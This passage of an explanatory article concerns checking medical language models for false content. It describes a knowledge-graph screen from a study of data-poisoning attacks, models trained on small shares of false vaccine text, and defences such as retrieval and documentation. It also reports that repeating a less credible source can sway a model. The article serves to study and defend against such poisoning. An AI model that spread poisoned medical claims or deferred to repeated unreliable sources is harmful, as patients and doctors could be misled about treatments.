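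Comparing a rewrite with its original also can't reveal errors in the original. The French instructions required the model to keep every medical fact, so a faithful rewrite of a page with a wrong dose keeps the wrong dose. A builder could instead tell the model to correct mistakes, but the model would then rely on its own knowledge, which may be wrong or out of date. Supplying a current guideline with each page would reduce that problem, but the builder would have to find the right guideline for millions of pages.

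### Screening answers against a knowledge graph

Some false text will get through all of these checks, so developers also need to check what the finished model writes. Alber and colleagues built a screen for this using a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the relationships between them. The graph, BIOS, has 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 relationships, which an algorithm extracted from PubMed papers and abstracts.

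The screen works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 finds the medical relationships in a passage and writes each one as a triplet, such as "aspirin / does not treat / hemorrhagic stroke".
2. An embedding model matches each part of the triplet to the closest term in the graph. This allows "lung cancer" to match "lung carcinoma". If an exact match exists, the software ignores the others.
3. The software looks up the matched triplet, and treats the statement as true if the graph contains it and false if it doesn't.
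4. If the original statement was negative, the software reverses the result. The graph does not list aspirin as a treatment for hemorrhagic stroke, so the statement in the first step counts as true.

According to the abstract of *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the screen captures 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 of 85.7%. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

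F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With a precision of 80.3% and a recall of 91.9%, this comes to 85.7%. These figures sound good, but F1 takes no account of the harmless passages that a screen correctly leaves alone. The supplement also gives the screen's accuracy, 78.1%, and this is enough to work out how it treats harmless passages. If h is the share of test passages that were harmful, then

accuracy = 1 − h(1 − R) − hR(1/P − 1)

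where the first deduction is for harmful passages that the screen missed and the second is for false alarms. Solving for h gives 71%. False alarms then make up 16% of all passages, while harmless passages make up only 29%, so the screen wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

This would make the screen very hard to use on ordinary answers. If 7% of a model's passages were harmful, as in the vaccine experiment, the screen would flag nearly 60% of them all, and about nine in ten of those flags would be false. Much of the trouble may come from the first step, because the figures for manual extraction imply a lower false-alarm rate of about 22%, although on a different mix of passages. The screen could still help choose which answers a stronger check should examine.

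The screen also misses an important kind of error, the wrong dose. The relationships that the supplement lists for BIOS include "may treat", "may cause" and "contraindication", but none covers doses. So the statement that amoxicillin treats pneumonia gets the same result whether the answer recommends 500 mg or 5,000 mg. The screen can't detect a missing warning either, because it checks only what the answer contains.

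A better graph would help, but good ones are scarce. Alber and colleagues also tried the US government's UMLS vocabularies, but these captured only about 11% of true, harmless relationships. The vocabularies have no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation for it.

### Answering from guidelines

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. When a guideline changes, the developer can replace one document without retraining the model.

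Alber and colleagues tried retrieval on a model they had trained on data containing 0.001% false vaccine text. The software searched 23.5 million PubMed abstracts and added the most similar one to each prompt. They also tried instructing the model to follow evidence-based medicine and avoid harm. They fine-tuned another model, whose training data contained 0.1% false text, on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of the three methods significantly reduced harmful output.

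The result is weak evidence against retrieval. The researchers point out that the models had no training in following instructions or using supplied documents, and the search returned only nine different abstracts. An abstract on a similar subject is also less likely than a guideline to answer the question. The test could easily have missed a modest benefit, because with 300 passages in each group, a fall in harmful output from 7% to 5% would not be statistically significant.

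A more lasting problem is that models often handle conflicting documents badly. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently chose the trustworthy source when given several texts with different answers. Llama models favoured whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often favoured the last. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models generally prefer more credible sources, but that repeating a less credible source can reverse this preference. If a search returns one guideline and four copies of a supplement seller's article, a model could therefore give the wrong answer.

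*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger and newer models became better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at taking a source's reliability into account. The models could judge reliability moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41 between their ratings of sources and the reference ratings. But the correlation between a source's reference rating and how far its claim changed a model's answer was only 0.09.

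Asking a model to assess the documents first may not help much. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), this raised an open OpenAI model's score on a test of common misconceptions from 85.03 to 85.19. A developer of a medical chatbot should therefore restrict the search to a collection that clinicians maintain, and remove old versions of each guideline. The chatbot should also show the guideline's date and a link, so a doctor can check the answer.

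### What official bodies ask developers to document

Outsiders can judge these checks only if developers record them. In July 2026 the US health department published *Approaches to Developing Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets and Areas for Future Research*, a review by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The review covers datasets of real or synthetic health records, not web pages, and does not represent the department's official position.

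The review describes what a "gold standard" dataset should have. Clinical experts should help to label and validate the data, developers should set criteria for quality in advance, and annotators should follow a standard protocol. Developers should also use feedback to keep improving the dataset. Few public datasets come close, as the review's count of 27 shows:

| Documentation | Datasets |
|---|---|
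| How the developers created the dataset | 10 of 27 |
| How annotators labelled it | 7 of 27 |
| How the developers validated synthetic data | 6 of the 9 synthetic datasets |
| A public user guide | 6 of 27 |

By these criteria, Essential AI's medical dataset is well documented, because the company published its rules, labels and labelling model. It scores poorly on clinical expertise, because the company does not report having clinicians check the medical labels.

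NORC also recommends involving patients in labelling, because they know the words people use for their symptoms. It cites a study in which non-experts labelled hospital discharge summaries almost as well as experts. Using non-experts could make some checks on web text cheaper, such as whether a page is an advertisement. The study is less relevant to checking whether a dose is right, which still requires someone with medical or pharmaceutical training.

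The review encourages developers to publish a model card for the finished model, a short summary of its data sources, intended uses, performance and limitations. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026), a research proposal with no official status, adds a datasheet for the training data and a provenance record that software can process. It aims to make a model's claims traceable to its data and to every change developers made to that data.

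The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template asks for the main web domains they scraped. Readers could learn from this list that a model's training text included pages from a supplement shop, but not which pages the developer kept or whether a language model rewrote them.

A useful record of medical web text would include each page's address, crawl date, labels and safety score, and the original version of any rewritten page. If health authorities later withdrew a treatment guideline, the developer could find every copy in the training text and test whether the model still gives the old advice.
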